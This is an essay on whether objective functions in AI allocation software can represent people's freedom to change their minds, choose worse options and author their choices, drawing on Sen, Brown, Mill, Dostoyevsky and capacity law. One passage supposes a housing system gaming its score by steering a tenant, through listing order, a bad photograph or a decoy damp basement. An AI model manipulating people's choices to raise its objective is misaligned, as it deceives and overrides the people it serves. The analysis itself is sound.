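# Can an objective function capture human agency? Changing one's mind, choosing inefficiently and being wrong when AI allocates

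## What it would mean for an objective function to capture agency

An objective function is a rule that gives every outcome, or every course of events, a number. A system that uses one looks for the achievable outcome with the highest number. Many allocation systems, which decide who gets which goods, services, times, places or options, work this way. They might assign pupils to school places, patients to clinic appointments, staff to supermarket shifts or food bank crates to households. A designer writes down what makes one allocation better than another, and software searches for the best.

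Suppose a clinic has one free appointment today and one on Friday, and two patients, Omar and Lena. Its software rates today's slot at 9 for Omar and 8 for Lena, and Friday's at 4 for Omar and 6 for Lena. Seeing Omar today and Lena on Friday adds up to 15, and the reverse adds up to 12, so the software books Omar for today and Lena for Friday. Real systems compare far more combinations, usually after constraints such as a doctor's working hours have ruled some out.

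Lena gets the slot she values less, which is bound to happen to somebody when good slots are scarce. But the sum leaves out that nobody asked her, that she may call on Thursday with a different plan, and that she might have picked something that suited her even worse if given the choice.

Agency here means a person's capacity to form aims, choose among real alternatives and have the choice make a difference. Definitions vary a good deal, and the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton advise against looking for a canonical one. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a set of dimensions, each more or less developed, and lists seven capacities, from representing one's surroundings and having goals to planning, learning from feedback and acting without outside control. Even a robot vacuum cleaner has some of them. Chai and Railton also point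 to a difference that matters for allocation. Today's AI systems mostly receive their end goals from outside, as when a passenger gives a driverless car its destination, while humans revise their end goals as well as their plans.

When a system decides who gets what, "agency" can mean three separate things. *Changing course* means that Lena can take the Friday appointment and later drop it, or come to want something else. *Choosing a worse option* means that she can take the slot that suits her less without being overridden for that reason alone; a claim to this treatment is a right to be wrong. *Authorship* means that the result came about because she chose it. A clinic that lets Lena choose once and then locks the booking gives her authorship but doesn't let her change course. Software that predicted all her wishes, including her changes of mind, and always fulfilled them would give her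 everything she would have chosen, but she would lack authorship because her choices wouldn't have brought about the results.

### Ana's two routes to the same flat

Suppose a housing office has two vacant flats. Flat A is worth 10 to Ana and flat B is worth 7. In one case, the office's software assigns her A. In another, the office shows her both flats and she picks A. An objective that measures only results scores both cases 10. Letting Ana choose doesn't raise the score, and if showing her the flats takes even a minute of staff time that could improve results elsewhere, it lowers the total that the software is built to maximise.

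To separate the two worlds, the designer has to include in the description of the outcome who chose and from what options. Writers on the economist Amartya Sen call the result alone the "culmination outcome" and the result together with how it came about the "comprehensive outcome". In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) gives "process significance" as one reason why the act of choosing matters, meaning that people's preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. He holds that maximisation can accommodate this, but only with significant changes to the regularities that standard models of rational choice assume.

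The simplest change is a bonus, c, which the objective adds whenever Ana chooses for herself from at least two flats.

| Course of events | Flat only | c = 2 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software assigns A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ana picks A from A and B | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Ana picks B from A and B | 7 | 9 | 11 |

Now the two routes to flat A get different scores. The problem is in the bottom row, where Ana picks B. With a bonus c of 2, that outcome scores 9, less than the 10 for assigning her A, so software that predicts she will pick B will not let her choose. If the software instead puts the probability that she picks B at p, offering the choice has an expected score of 10 + c − 3p, which beats 10 only when c is greater than 3p. The bonus gives Ana some protection but hardly a right to be wrong, because with c at 2 she keeps her choice only if the probability that she picks B is below two thirds.

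With a bonus above 3, the system scores higher by letting Ana choose, whichever flat she picks. But the score is still 3 points higher if she picks A than if she picks B, so the system can raise its expected score by steering her towards A, for example by listing A first or showing B in a bad photograph. It can also swap B for a damp basement worth 1. Ana will then pick A, she will have chosen from two flats, and the score will be 14, the highest in the table. A designer can fix these problems, say by counting only alternatives that Ana might really take, or by subtracting points for steering, but each fix requires a further fact about Ana or about the system's own behaviour.

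To capture changes of mind, an objective function must also account for choices over time. If Ana picks B on Monday and asks for A on Thursday, it must cover the whole week. If she never asks to switch, it must still reflect whether she could have. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot do this unless the state includes the history.

### Why "can it be captured?" has a trivial answer

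In one sense the answer is yes before anybody has thought about agency at all. Economists have long known when a pattern of choices looks as if it came from maximising a function. Dean, in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, a set of lecture notes, proves the basic result for a finite set of options. Some utility function fits the choices if and only if they meet two conditions:

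- If someone picks an option from a large set, she also picks it from any smaller set that contains it.
- If she would be happy to pick either of two options from a small set, then in any larger set she either picks both or picks neither.

The proof uses choices between pairs of options to define a preference ranking. The two conditions guarantee that this ranking is complete and has no cycles, so one can assign numbers to the options in that order.

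The theorem implies that if the numbers come from Ana's choices and she picks B, the function that fits her gives B the higher number. She therefore cannot pick the lower-valued option by mistake. A right to be wrong has meaning only if the 10 and the 7 come from somewhere else, such as what she said last month, what she will think in a year, or a surveyor's report. Each of these sources can be wrong about her.

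Such choices also don't determine the size of the gap, because any utilities that keep the same order fit them equally well. Dean's example is someone who chooses Jaffa Cakes over Kit Kats and Kit Kats over crisps, whose utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100,000, −1 and −2. So Ana's choices between flats don't give enough information to compare c with 3. Her choices between procedures would help, since one could ask whether she would rather have the office assign her A or choose for herself and end up with B.

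Even the two conditions are weaker than they look. Dean describes a diner who orders steak tartare when the menu offers steak tartare, chicken and frogs' legs, but orders chicken when the frogs' legs are missing. That breaks the first condition. But the diner may take frogs' legs as a sign that the kitchen can be trusted with raw beef, in which case "steak tartare in a good kitchen" and "steak tartare in a doubtful one" are different options and the inconsistency disappears. This redescribes the option in the same way as writing "A, by her own choice" in place of "A".

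A designer can repeat this move indefinitely. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an article from the research group AI Impacts, discusses the common observation about AI systems that any behaviour, even that of a creature that just twitches, is consistent with maximising some utility function. Such a function can score 1 for whatever the creature does, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 for anything else. An ideal housing officer who always treats Ana exactly as she should also maximises a function of this kind. But to write it down, the designer would already have to know what the officer would do in every case, and the designer wanted the function in order to work that out.

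### Turning moral rules into goals

Philosophers have had a parallel argument about morality. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its outcome is the best available. Many moral rules seem not to fit this view, because they forbid certain acts even when the results would be good. To "consequentialise" such a rule is to rewrite it as a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes the philosopher James Dreier's recipe, which is to take the features of an action that the theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. "Keep your promises" becomes "a broken promise is a bad consequence". For an absolute ban, the badness outweighs everything else. In an example from *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017), a ban on lying becomes an instruction that each agent treat her own lies as infinitely bad.

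*Consequentializing Moral Theories* (Portmore, 2007) argues that any plausible moral theory can be restated as a ranking of outcomes. If so, the same can be done for the rule "do not override Ana merely because she is choosing badly". Outcomes that contain such an override are ranked at the bottom.

Critics have called the results gimmicky. An older objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* traces to E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross, is that the ranking gets the order of explanation backwards. On this view, if a broken promise makes the world worse, that is because breaking promises is wrong. This might not matter to a software designer, and some philosophers who consequentialise for purely practical reasons readily admit that the ranking explains nothing. Seth Lazar, for example, does it to apply decision theory to moral rules when information is imperfect,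 which is close to the housing office's position.

Campbell Brown shows where the recipe fails. He represents a moral theory as a function that picks out the permissible options for any agent facing any set of possible worlds. The theory is consequentialist if the permissible worlds are always the top ones in a complete ranking, and exactly one ranking fits. He proves that a theory is consequentialist exactly when it meets three conditions, each of which is violated by some familiar moral view.

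**Agent neutrality** requires that the permissible options be the same no matter who is choosing. Side constraints limit how others may treat a person, even when breaking one would prevent more violations elsewhere. They break this condition because each agent must avoid the world in which that agent commits the violation.

There can be **no moral dilemmas**, so some option must always be permissible. If Ana and a neighbour each had an absolute right to the flat of their choice, and both chose flat A, the office would do wrong whatever it did.

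**Dominance** requires that if one option is permissible and another is not, the second cannot become permissible while the first is still available. Brown tests this on a rule that permits anything with at least 80% of the best available well-being. Offered worlds worth 100, 80 and 120, an agent may choose 100 or 120 but not 80. If the 120 is replaced with a 60, the 80 becomes permissible even though the 100 is still available. No single ranking can produce both results. Rules that let people sacrifice their own interests can fail in the same way.

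The dominance condition is most relevant to the freedom to choose badly. A housing office might well decide that tenants can take a worse flat as long as it is not *too much* worse than the best on offer. That policy has the same structure as Brown's 80% rule.

One could try to avoid these limits by making value relative to the agent or to the set of options. Brown replies that too many rankings would then fit the same verdicts about what to choose. How my possible outcomes rank against yours never affects what either of us should choose, so we can change those comparisons freely, and there is no single thing that everyone ought to maximise. He thinks the limits count in favour of consequentialism, since a doctrine that could accommodate every moral view would have no content.

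Others have tried to avoid his conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal to handle dilemmas with a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so every option loses to another. A programmer could not write this ranking as an objective function, because numbers cannot be ordered in a circle. Suikkanen (2020) offers five constructions of his own in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*. The encyclopedia also counts as consequentialist some theories that use two rankings and permit an act unless some alternative beats it on both. Software with one objective function would still need a rule for merging the two rankings.

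For allocation, agent neutrality seems the least serious problem. The office needs a function for its own software, not one that every agent should share, and it can penalise its own overrides as heavily as it likes. Dominance is harder to judge. Brown assumes that any set of worlds could be somebody's set of options, and grants that dropping this assumption may open another way to consequentialise. Including the options in the description of the outcome comes close to dropping it. "Ana picks B from A and B" cannot occur when a third flat is also on offer, so dominance no longer rules anything out. But descriptions this detailed also made the answer trivial.

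### Expression, incentive and knowledge

The issue becomes substantive once someone has to write the function down and run it. Three questions are then open.

Expression is the question of whether a function can express agency at all, using a description of outcomes that someone could state in advance. The bonus c is a crude attempt to do this. It distinguishes between the two routes to flat A, which a score for flats alone cannot do, but it does not account for Ana's change of mind on Thursday.

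The incentive criterion is whether maximising the function would lead a system to respect agency. A function can rank Ana's free choice above an assignment, as the designer intended, and still give its highest score to offering her a choice between a good flat and a damp basement. The ranking may be right for every case the designer had in mind, but a maximiser will also search cases the designer did not consider.

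Capturing agency depends on whether the system can know its inputs before people have chosen. The office needs the 10, the 7, the probability p and the size of c while Ana is still looking at floor plans. Sen's other reason for attending to the act of choice matters here. He calls it "decisional inescapability", meaning that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. If Ana has to sign a lease by Friday, she will sign for one of the flats, but she may not have a settled ranking for the software to find.

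## The case for being allowed to choose badly

Ana might sign for flat B because she has misjudged it. She might also know that A is better and take B because the office so obviously expects her to take A. The best-known defence of that second kind of choice comes from Dostoyevsky's novel *Notes from Underground* (1864). Its narrator, a retired civil servant of forty, refuses out of spite to see a doctor about his liver, though he knows he is hurting only himself. NYU's annotation of the novel describes it as a critique or parody of *What Is to Be Done?*, a utopian novel that Nikolay Chernyshevsky published in 1863.

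### The advantage missing from the list

The narrator attacks the belief that people act badly only because they don't know their own interests, and so would all choose well if they were enlightened. He first argues from history that people who fully understood their interests have often acted against them, though nobody forced them to.

He then asks how the reformers know what those interests are. He says they take them from statistical averages and economic formulas, which give them a list of prosperity, wealth, freedom, peace and so on. He finds independent choice missing from the list, "whatever that independence may cost and wherever it may lead". Freedom is already on the list, so he must want something other than a large amount of it. A planner could supply freedom as one benefit among several and still decide how much of it is good for everybody.

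He also considers whether the reformers could fix their list of advantages by adding choice to it, which amounts to the bonus c in the housing example. He answers that choice fits no classification, because people will sacrifice everything else on the list for it. An imagined opponent objects that it is still an advantage, which is right in the trivial sense that any behaviour maximises something. The narrator half agrees, conceding that a stupid caprice may be worth more to us than anything else on earth. His complaint is most convincing as an objection about timing, since nobody could have put the caprice's value on the list beforehand.

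Next he supposes that science finds the laws of human behaviour. Every action could then be listed in a table, like logarithms, and no questions would remain because the answers would already be there. Even if people were so prosperous that they needed only to sleep, eat cakes and continue the species, he says, they would still do something harmful and absurd to prove that they are human beings and not piano keys played by the laws of nature.

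He foresees the reply that the chaos and curses could also be calculated, and so prevented. He says man would then go mad on purpose, to be rid of reason and win the argument.

This argument fails logically. If the scientists can list his curse in a table, they can list his madness too, along with each new act of defiance. Someone who reads a prediction of her own next act can often do the opposite, so a prediction she sees in advance is never reliable. But she cannot deliberately defy a prediction she hasn't seen, and a housing office need not show Ana its forecast. Going mad would also leave him with less of the free choice he is trying to defend.

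He gives a better answer a few lines later, when his opponents protest that they are not touching his will and only want it to coincide, of its own accord, with his interests. He replies that twice two makes four without his will. His complaint holds even if his choices are predictable. Omar's friend may know exactly what Omar will order in a restaurant, but that doesn't entitle the friend to order for him.

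The defiance is also hard to measure in advance. The cake-eaters rebel because somebody has arranged their happiness for them, so a survey of what they wanted before the arrangement began would not have revealed their wish to rebel.

It is uncertain how far this applies to anyone else. In laboratory experiments, people give up some money to decide for themselves, which is a much milder preference. The narrator himself, in his last chapter of argument, swears that he doesn't believe a word of what he has written, then adds that perhaps he does. The only reason he gives for other people to put up with his bad choices is that they are his. Philosophers have proposed other reasons. Some hold that people learn from mistakes, some that a choice that could not go wrong is not a choice, and some that overriding a competent person insults her even when it does her good.

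### Learning from mistakes

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill compares judgement to a muscle that grows stronger only with use. He grants that someone who never chose for himself might still end up on a good path and avoid harm, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. Mill also valued choice for reasons beyond strengthening judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* quotes his remark that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is the best in itself.

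In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) applies the point about learning to whole societies. He begins with nudges, which change how options appear, and so what people tend to pick, without removing any. For example, an employer might enrol all staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Koralus asks how the default affects their ability to adapt, as well as the usual question of whether it makes them better off.

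Koralus points out that for much of the twentieth century, many employees in Europe and the United States could expect a pension that required little or no decision from them, so accepting whatever the employer offered was a sensible habit. When pensions changed, it became a bad habit, and these people had had little practice in planning. Today's default plans favour index funds, which hold a broad slice of the market. These could also become a poor choice, for instance if they attracted so much money that markets grew unstable. Koralus doesn't predict this, but he worries that every default depends on a model of how the world works, and somebody has to notice when the model is out of date. Markets and science are good at exposing outdated models because many people try things and respond to what happens. He considers preserving this experimentation more important than the immediate results.

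AI could extend nudging from occasional decisions to most of those a person makes, and tailor each nudge to that person. Koralus expects this to do two kinds of damage. First, if everybody sees a different warning or default, people have no shared experience to draw on when criticising the policy. Second, if an assistant screens out options that its model rates as poor, its users rarely discover when the model is wrong. They may not even miss those options, because people learn what they value partly by making decisions.

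The same thing can happen in the housing office. If the software always assigns Ana and people like her to flat A, nobody learns how they would have fared in B, and B keeps its score of 7 even if they would have loved it.

That is a good reason for somebody to try flat B, but not yet a reason to let Ana decide, because the office could learn as much by assigning a few tenants to B at random. Ana might learn something from a mistake herself, but people don't reliably do so. In *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses*, a thesis on moral wrongdoing, Wright (2009) observes that almost any wrong act may lead to moral learning or just as easily to confusion, and that forcing people to act rightly might sometimes teach them better.

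Other mistakes kill people before they can learn from them. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly imagines a man about to drink anti-freeze that he takes for a sports drink. She tells him what it is and he doesn't believe her, so she grabs his arm. She argues that many ordinary choices are like this one, and that governments should pass laws to protect people from them. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, require people to save more and limit their debts. She thinks education and high prices haven't worked well enough, since about 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't. She judges any such law by whether it does people more good than harm, including the psychological and social harm of interfering.

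Someone who defends bad choices only because people learn from them can accept that test, counting the lost lesson as one more downside of interfering. Researchers who put effort back into AI assistance are partly trying to find out how large that downside is. It will often be large enough to justify letting people make minor mistakes they can undo, but not to justify leaving the man with the anti-freeze alone.

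### Whether a choice must be able to go wrong

If the office has withdrawn every flat except the best one, Ana deserves little credit for taking it. Green (2007), in a set of course notes titled *Rights to Do Wrong*, suggests that making the right choice is less valuable if the wrong one is impossible. Green is discussing Jeremy Waldron's article "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981), which examines the puzzling but common idea that someone can have a right to do something wrong. Waldron's examples, as Wright lists them, include a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity and a man who is rude in a railway carriage.

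On Wright's reading, Waldron argues from the generality of rights. A right covers a range of choices that matter to how a person defines herself, and some of those choices will be wrong. If the wrong ones were removed, what remained would be too feeble to need a right. Waldron doesn't claim that people who choose wrongly will learn from their behaviour.

Wright asks why, if rights exist to promote autonomy, we shouldn't check each act separately and interfere with the ones that don't promote it. A woman who joins a racist organisation and shuts out all other opinions, for example, is probably becoming less autonomous. Wright finds no explicit answer in Waldron, so he offers his own. He argues that outsiders are biased and fallible, and so likely to frustrate the autonomy they mean to promote. A general right guards against their errors. But this justification depends on outsiders judging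 badly, so better forecasting software would steadily weaken the right.

It is also doubtful that people need *wrong* options. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) argues that they can make morally significant choices among permitted acts, as long as some are better than others. *Defending the right to do wrong* argues the opposite, that an autonomous life requires some protected choice to do wrong. Ana would still have something to decide if the office withdrew B and offered her two equally good flats, one quiet and one sunny.

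The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, but that autonomy has value only when a person uses it to pursue something good, so a bad choice is no better for being free. This is a serious objection to a right to ruin oneself, but a much weaker one to a right to be inefficient, because flat B is still worth having even though it scores lower than flat A. Someone who spends every Saturday playing the violin badly is also pursuing a real good, and Raz has no reason to deny its value.

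In "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969), Harry Frankfurt disputed the idea that people are responsible for a choice only if they had alternatives. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide and will step in if Jones is going to decide against it. Jones decides on the act for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible. Critics have asked how Black could know in time unless something had already settled Jones's decision. If the example survives that criticism, people can be responsible for a choice that had only one possible outcome.

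Suppose the housing software plays Black's role. It shows Ana both flats, but will assign her A the moment she reaches for the lease on B. She signs for A. By Frankfurt's reasoning the signature is hers, so she has authorship, and she may never find out that B was unavailable. It would be a mistake to conclude that the software has treated her well. Her authorship doesn't show that she was free to take B, the worse flat, just as Jones's responsibility for his choice doesn't give Black permission to stand ready to override it.

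### Help that leaves something to steer

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) describes a similar case in *Free to Optimize*. A very powerful AI forecasts that you will earn $999,750. Its goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. On one view you made 99.975% of the money yourself, but on another your work made no difference, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would do nothing. An AI that gave you a million dollars regardless and then left you alone would have helped you more and interfered less.

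| You earn | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

Readers of the post suggested comparing what would happen if you worked more or less hard, and checking whether the outcomes differ in proportion to the effort. Earning an extra dollar adds nothing to your total with the top-up, but adds a dollar with the flat gift. A designer could calculate how closely outcomes track effort and reward a system for keeping them in proportion.

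Yudkowsky complicates the example by supposing that the AI gave you the flat million because it had worked out that you would then end up with exactly $1,999,750, the total it wanted. The payment is the same, but the defender of the second view objects again. What you want therefore depends on how the AI reached its decision as well as on what it did. Yudkowsky accepts this, and counts the wish not to be "optimized too hard by an outside agent" as a real part of human morality.

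He tentatively proposes a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to use for their own purposes, and without "meddling gods" who adjust things for individuals. People who build aeroplanes, for example, learn how gravity works and design for it, without expecting exceptions. He took the idea from the legal doctrine of precedent, which lets people plan because they can predict what courts will do, though he thinks modern law has grown far too complicated for that.

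A housing office could follow this advice by publishing its points system and the usual waiting times, and leaving tenants to work out when to apply and for what. Some would misread the rules and end up in worse flats than the software would have found for them. Yudkowsky says only that he has yet to think of a less harmful form of help, not that his proposal is the best one.

### Competent people and unwise decisions

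Suppose the office is right about flat B, Ana would learn nothing from living there, and she has plenty of other choices in her life. Overriding her may still wrong her. *Paternalism at a Distance* sets out the philosopher Jonathan Quong's version of this claim. Paternalists typically act on the judgement that someone cannot advance her own interests effectively, and Quong argues that this denies her standing as a free and equal citizen. Raz, who saw no value in bad choices, also objected to coercion partly because it expresses disrespect, and both objections apply even when the result is good.

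A related idea in disability care is the "dignity of risk". Robert Perske, who ran an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha, introduced it after visiting programmes in Denmark and Sweden. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, Perske (1972) argued that people with intellectual disabilities should face reasonable risks in their daily lives. He thought that overprotection endangered their dignity and kept them from the normal experience of taking risks, so his argument is partly about respect and partly about learning. Healthcare Organizational Ethics' *Dignity of risk* (2011) gives the example of a young man with a disability who takes great pleasure in his meals but may choke when he eats. His family and clinicians have to decide how much danger is acceptable, and a plan that only minimised choking would ignore the pleasure he gets from eating.

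The law in England and Wales has a firmer rule. Under section 1(4) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person may not be treated as unable to make a decision "merely because he makes an unwise ...". The Act presumes that people have capacity until someone establishes that they lack it, and others must take all practicable steps to help them decide before treating them as unable to do so. Others may decide for a person, in her best interests, only if she lacks capacity.

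The courts have applied this where the stakes were high. 39 Essex Chambers' *PC & NC v City of York Council* (2013) summarises the case of a woman, PC, who had married a man while he was serving 13 years for serious sexual offences. She believed that he was innocent and wanted to live with him after his release. Nobody disputed that he would be a serious risk to her, and the local authority went to court. The Court of Appeal ruled in the couple's favour. Global Health Rights' *PC and NC v. City of York Council* reproduces passages in which the court accepted that there is a space between an unwise decision and one that a person lacks the capacity to make, and that a person's autonomy operates within that space. The court said of women with capacity who make such a choice that "It is a judgment that they are entitled to make."

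Conly thinks that this kind of respect can be cruel, and that letting the man drink his anti-freeze because it was his decision would show no regard for him as a human being. She adds that everyone makes errors of reasoning, so a law against the consequences of those errors does not treat one group as inferior to another. That is a fair answer to Quong about general bans, since a ban on cigarettes binds the legislators too. It works less well for software that overrides Ana because of a forecast about her in particular.

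Mill answered cases like the anti-freeze with the example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If we cannot warn him, we may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but if he knows and still wants to cross, we must let him. On this view we may stop the drinker, because he doesn't want anti-freeze, but not Ana, who has seen both flats and wants B. Conly replies that knowledge comes in degrees. A motorcyclist may know the accident figures and still fail to imagine life after a head injury, and no neutral test shows when he is informed enough. She is right that any cut-off will be rough, but the Mental Capacity Act sets one anyway and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the decision away.

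Insult may also not be the right explanation of what is wrong with paternalism. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism*, criticises accounts that define paternalism by a negative judgement about another person, and argues that they lead to odd results. Allocation software may have no opinion of Ana at all, so any insult presumably comes from the office that decided her choice need not count.

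### Which of these reasons fit into a score

Learning is the easiest reason to fit into an objective function. Let L be the amount by which living in B would improve Ana's later choices. The software should let her take B whenever L is greater than the 3 points she loses. L is hard to estimate, but it is the same kind of quantity as the others in the function. However, this gives people only weak protection for choosing badly. L may be close to zero for an elderly tenant making her last move, and for anyone else the software may find a way to teach the same lesson with a smaller loss of points.

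The score can also include the value of having real alternatives, as it did with the bonus c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory that counts autonomy among the goods to promote can be equivalent to one built on autonomy, so long as the latter also aims at the greatest total. But the number of options is a poor measure of autonomy. Wright points out that a huge choice of bland political remarks matters less to autonomy than a single chance to criticise the government. A system that maximises autonomy will also restrict it now to increase it later. Mill accepted one such restriction, a ban on selling oneself into slavery, but a housing office could justify many more on the same grounds.

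The claim against being overridden is hard to express this way. Suppose the objective subtracts a penalty K each time the software overrides a competent tenant. If K is modest, a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh it. If K is larger than any possible gain from better flats, the software will still override Ana today whenever that prevents it from overriding two other tenants next month, because losing K is better than losing 2K. Yet Ana's claim is that the office should not do this to her, and the other tenants' claims don't cancel hers. A designer could penalise only the overrides that happen now, but the software would then rank the same course of events differently on different days. It is simpler to remove overrides from the list of permitted actions before the software compares any scores, just as the clinic's software rules out appointments when the doctor is at home. Ana's protection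 is then a side constraint outside the objective function.

The word "merely" in the Mental Capacity Act causes a further problem. The office may refuse Ana flat B because the ceiling has fallen in, but not because she would be happier in A. She could receive the same letter and move into the same flat in either case, so a score for flats and letters cannot distinguish the two cases. The objective would have to refer to the software's reasoning, which is the complication Yudkowsky ran into with the flat million. It would be more practical for a designer to keep the forecast of Ana's happiness out of the part of the program that decides whether to honour her choice.

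## Sen's two readers: personal rights against efficiency

Forbidding software to override people has a drawback. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that any rule that ranks outcomes and protects even a little personal choice must sometimes go against a preference that everybody shares. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either a prude reads it, a lewd reader reads it, or nobody does.

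| | The prude | The lewd reader |
|---|---|---|
| Best | c: nobody reads it | a: the prude reads it |
| Middle | a: the prude reads it | b: the lewd reader reads it |
| Worst | b: the lewd reader reads it | c: nobody reads it |

The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than have the lewd reader enjoy it. The lewd reader wants to read it, but he would rather have the prude read it, because he would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more.

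Now try to rank the three outcomes for the two of them together.

- Both prefer a to b. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off, and b fails this test because a suits both readers better. So a ranks above b.
- Outcomes b and c differ only in whether the lewd reader reads a book, which is his own business. He prefers b, so b ranks above c.
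- Outcomes c and a differ only in whether the prude reads a book, which is his business. He prefers c, so c ranks above a.

The ranking runs in a circle, and every outcome loses to another one, so no objective function can represent it.

The theorem generalises this. It shows that no rule for ranking outcomes can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for any preferences that people might have.
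- **The weak Pareto principle.** If everybody prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people are each *decisive* over at least one pair of outcomes. If such a person prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y, and if she prefers y to x, it ranks y above x, whatever anyone else wants.
- **No cycles.** The ranking never runs in a circle, so there is always a best outcome to choose.

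The two protected choices need not involve the same book. Suppose one person is decisive between w and x, and another between y and z. The first ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, z, w, x, y, and the second ranks them x, y, z, w. Their rights put w above x and y above z. Both also prefer x to y and z to w, so the social ranking again forms a circle, from w to x to y to z and back to w.

A designer can't avoid Sen's theorem by accepting a less orderly ranking. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) points out that the theorem, unlike Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem on combining people's rankings, doesn't assume transitivity (if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z). It also doesn't assume that the ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

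### What an allocator has to give up

A system that ranks allocations therefore cannot always honour both unanimous preferences and one protected choice for each of two people. But most preferences cause no conflict. If the prude and the lewd reader each cared only about his own reading, both would be content with b.

The trouble comes from *external preferences*, which are preferences about other people's lives. A clinic that asks patients only about their own appointments won't learn that someone would take a worse slot to keep a rival out of a good one. There are good reasons not to ask about such preferences. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recalls Bernard Williams's example of a majority so prejudiced that it finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. If the majority is large enough, adding up everyone's satisfaction favours removing the minority.

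But a system that leaves out external preferences has to give up the Pareto principle. If it counts only each reader's wishes about his own reading, it picks b, although both readers prefer a.

Chang examines a much broader claim by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. They argue that any measure of social welfare that counts something besides how well off each person is will sometimes favour a policy that makes everybody worse off. A score that includes the bonus c for letting Ana choose her own flat is such a measure. Suppose choosing would take Ana an afternoon, which she values at 1, and would keep her neighbours waiting. Everyone, including Ana, would rather the office assigned her flat A, which scores 10. If she has to choose and picks A, the score is 10 − 1 + 2 = 11, so the software makes her choose.

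The general argument starts with two situations in which each person is as well off in one as in the other, but which the objective scores differently because of something else. If the score changes smoothly, everybody can be made slightly better off in the lower-scoring situation while its score stays below the other's. Everybody then prefers the situation that the objective ranks lower.

Chang replies that an objective can put unanimity first and bring in fairness or rights only when people disagree. Ana's bonus would then count when her neighbours wanted to choose for her, but not when she agreed with them. Such an objective breaks some conditions that theorists often impose on measures of welfare. Chang thinks those conditions are too strict because they rule out rights that people can give up.

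*AI Alignment and Social Choice* applies Sen's example to people who rate an AI model's answers to a political question, and gives each rater a protected choice between some of the answers. The case for a right is weaker here than in Sen's example, because what a model tells everybody is hardly a private matter for one rater. The theorem applies more directly to systems that decide what happens to particular people. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models deployed AI systems themselves as social choice functions, rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision, so that researchers can test them against the established conditions of social choice theory.

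### Rights that people can trade away

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. The two readers could sign a contract in which the prude agrees to read the book and the lewd reader agrees not to. They would then get a, which both prefer to b, without either being forced. Chang defends this solution and quotes others who think it the more liberal view. Brian Barry, for example, held that a right protects people from unwanted interference but doesn't prevent them from using the right in a trade.

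Sen objected that Gibbard's system cuts back rights whenever they conflict with the Pareto principle. He also doubted the contract would work, since the lewd reader can't make sure the prude really reads the book. And the two might not want such a contract if they place some value on minding their own business.

Chang answers that difficulties of enforcement don't show that the trade would be undesirable. If one of the readers refuses it on principle, then all things considered he doesn't prefer a to b, and the conflict disappears. This is a good defence of the Pareto principle, but it creates a problem for an allocation system. Software that holds both men's rankings might calculate that they would sign, and hand the book to the prude straight away. But the rankings cover only who reads what, not whether the men would agree to the trade. They may not have decided that until someone offers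 it, so the system has to make the offer and wait for an answer.

It also matters which preferences planners use. Some economists want them to use people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they were fully informed and reasoned carefully. Chang notes that a Pareto principle based on these could justify forcing a trade on people who refuse it, or blocking one that they want. An office could then override Ana for her own good again.

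Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, show that the conflict also goes away if a person is decisive only when her choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on others. This restriction is reasonable for noise or smoke. In the book example, though, the only harm is that each man strongly minds what the other does. If a right lapses whenever somebody else minds enough, the people who most need it get the least protection from it.

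### Nozick's constraints

Robert Nozick responded to Sen in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by taking rights out of the ranking. On his view, people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights as they choose, and a ranking of outcomes may then guide any remaining decisions. If the two readers make no deal, the prude leaves the book alone, the lewd reader reads it, and society has nothing left to rank. The result is b, and Nozick accepts that it is inefficient.

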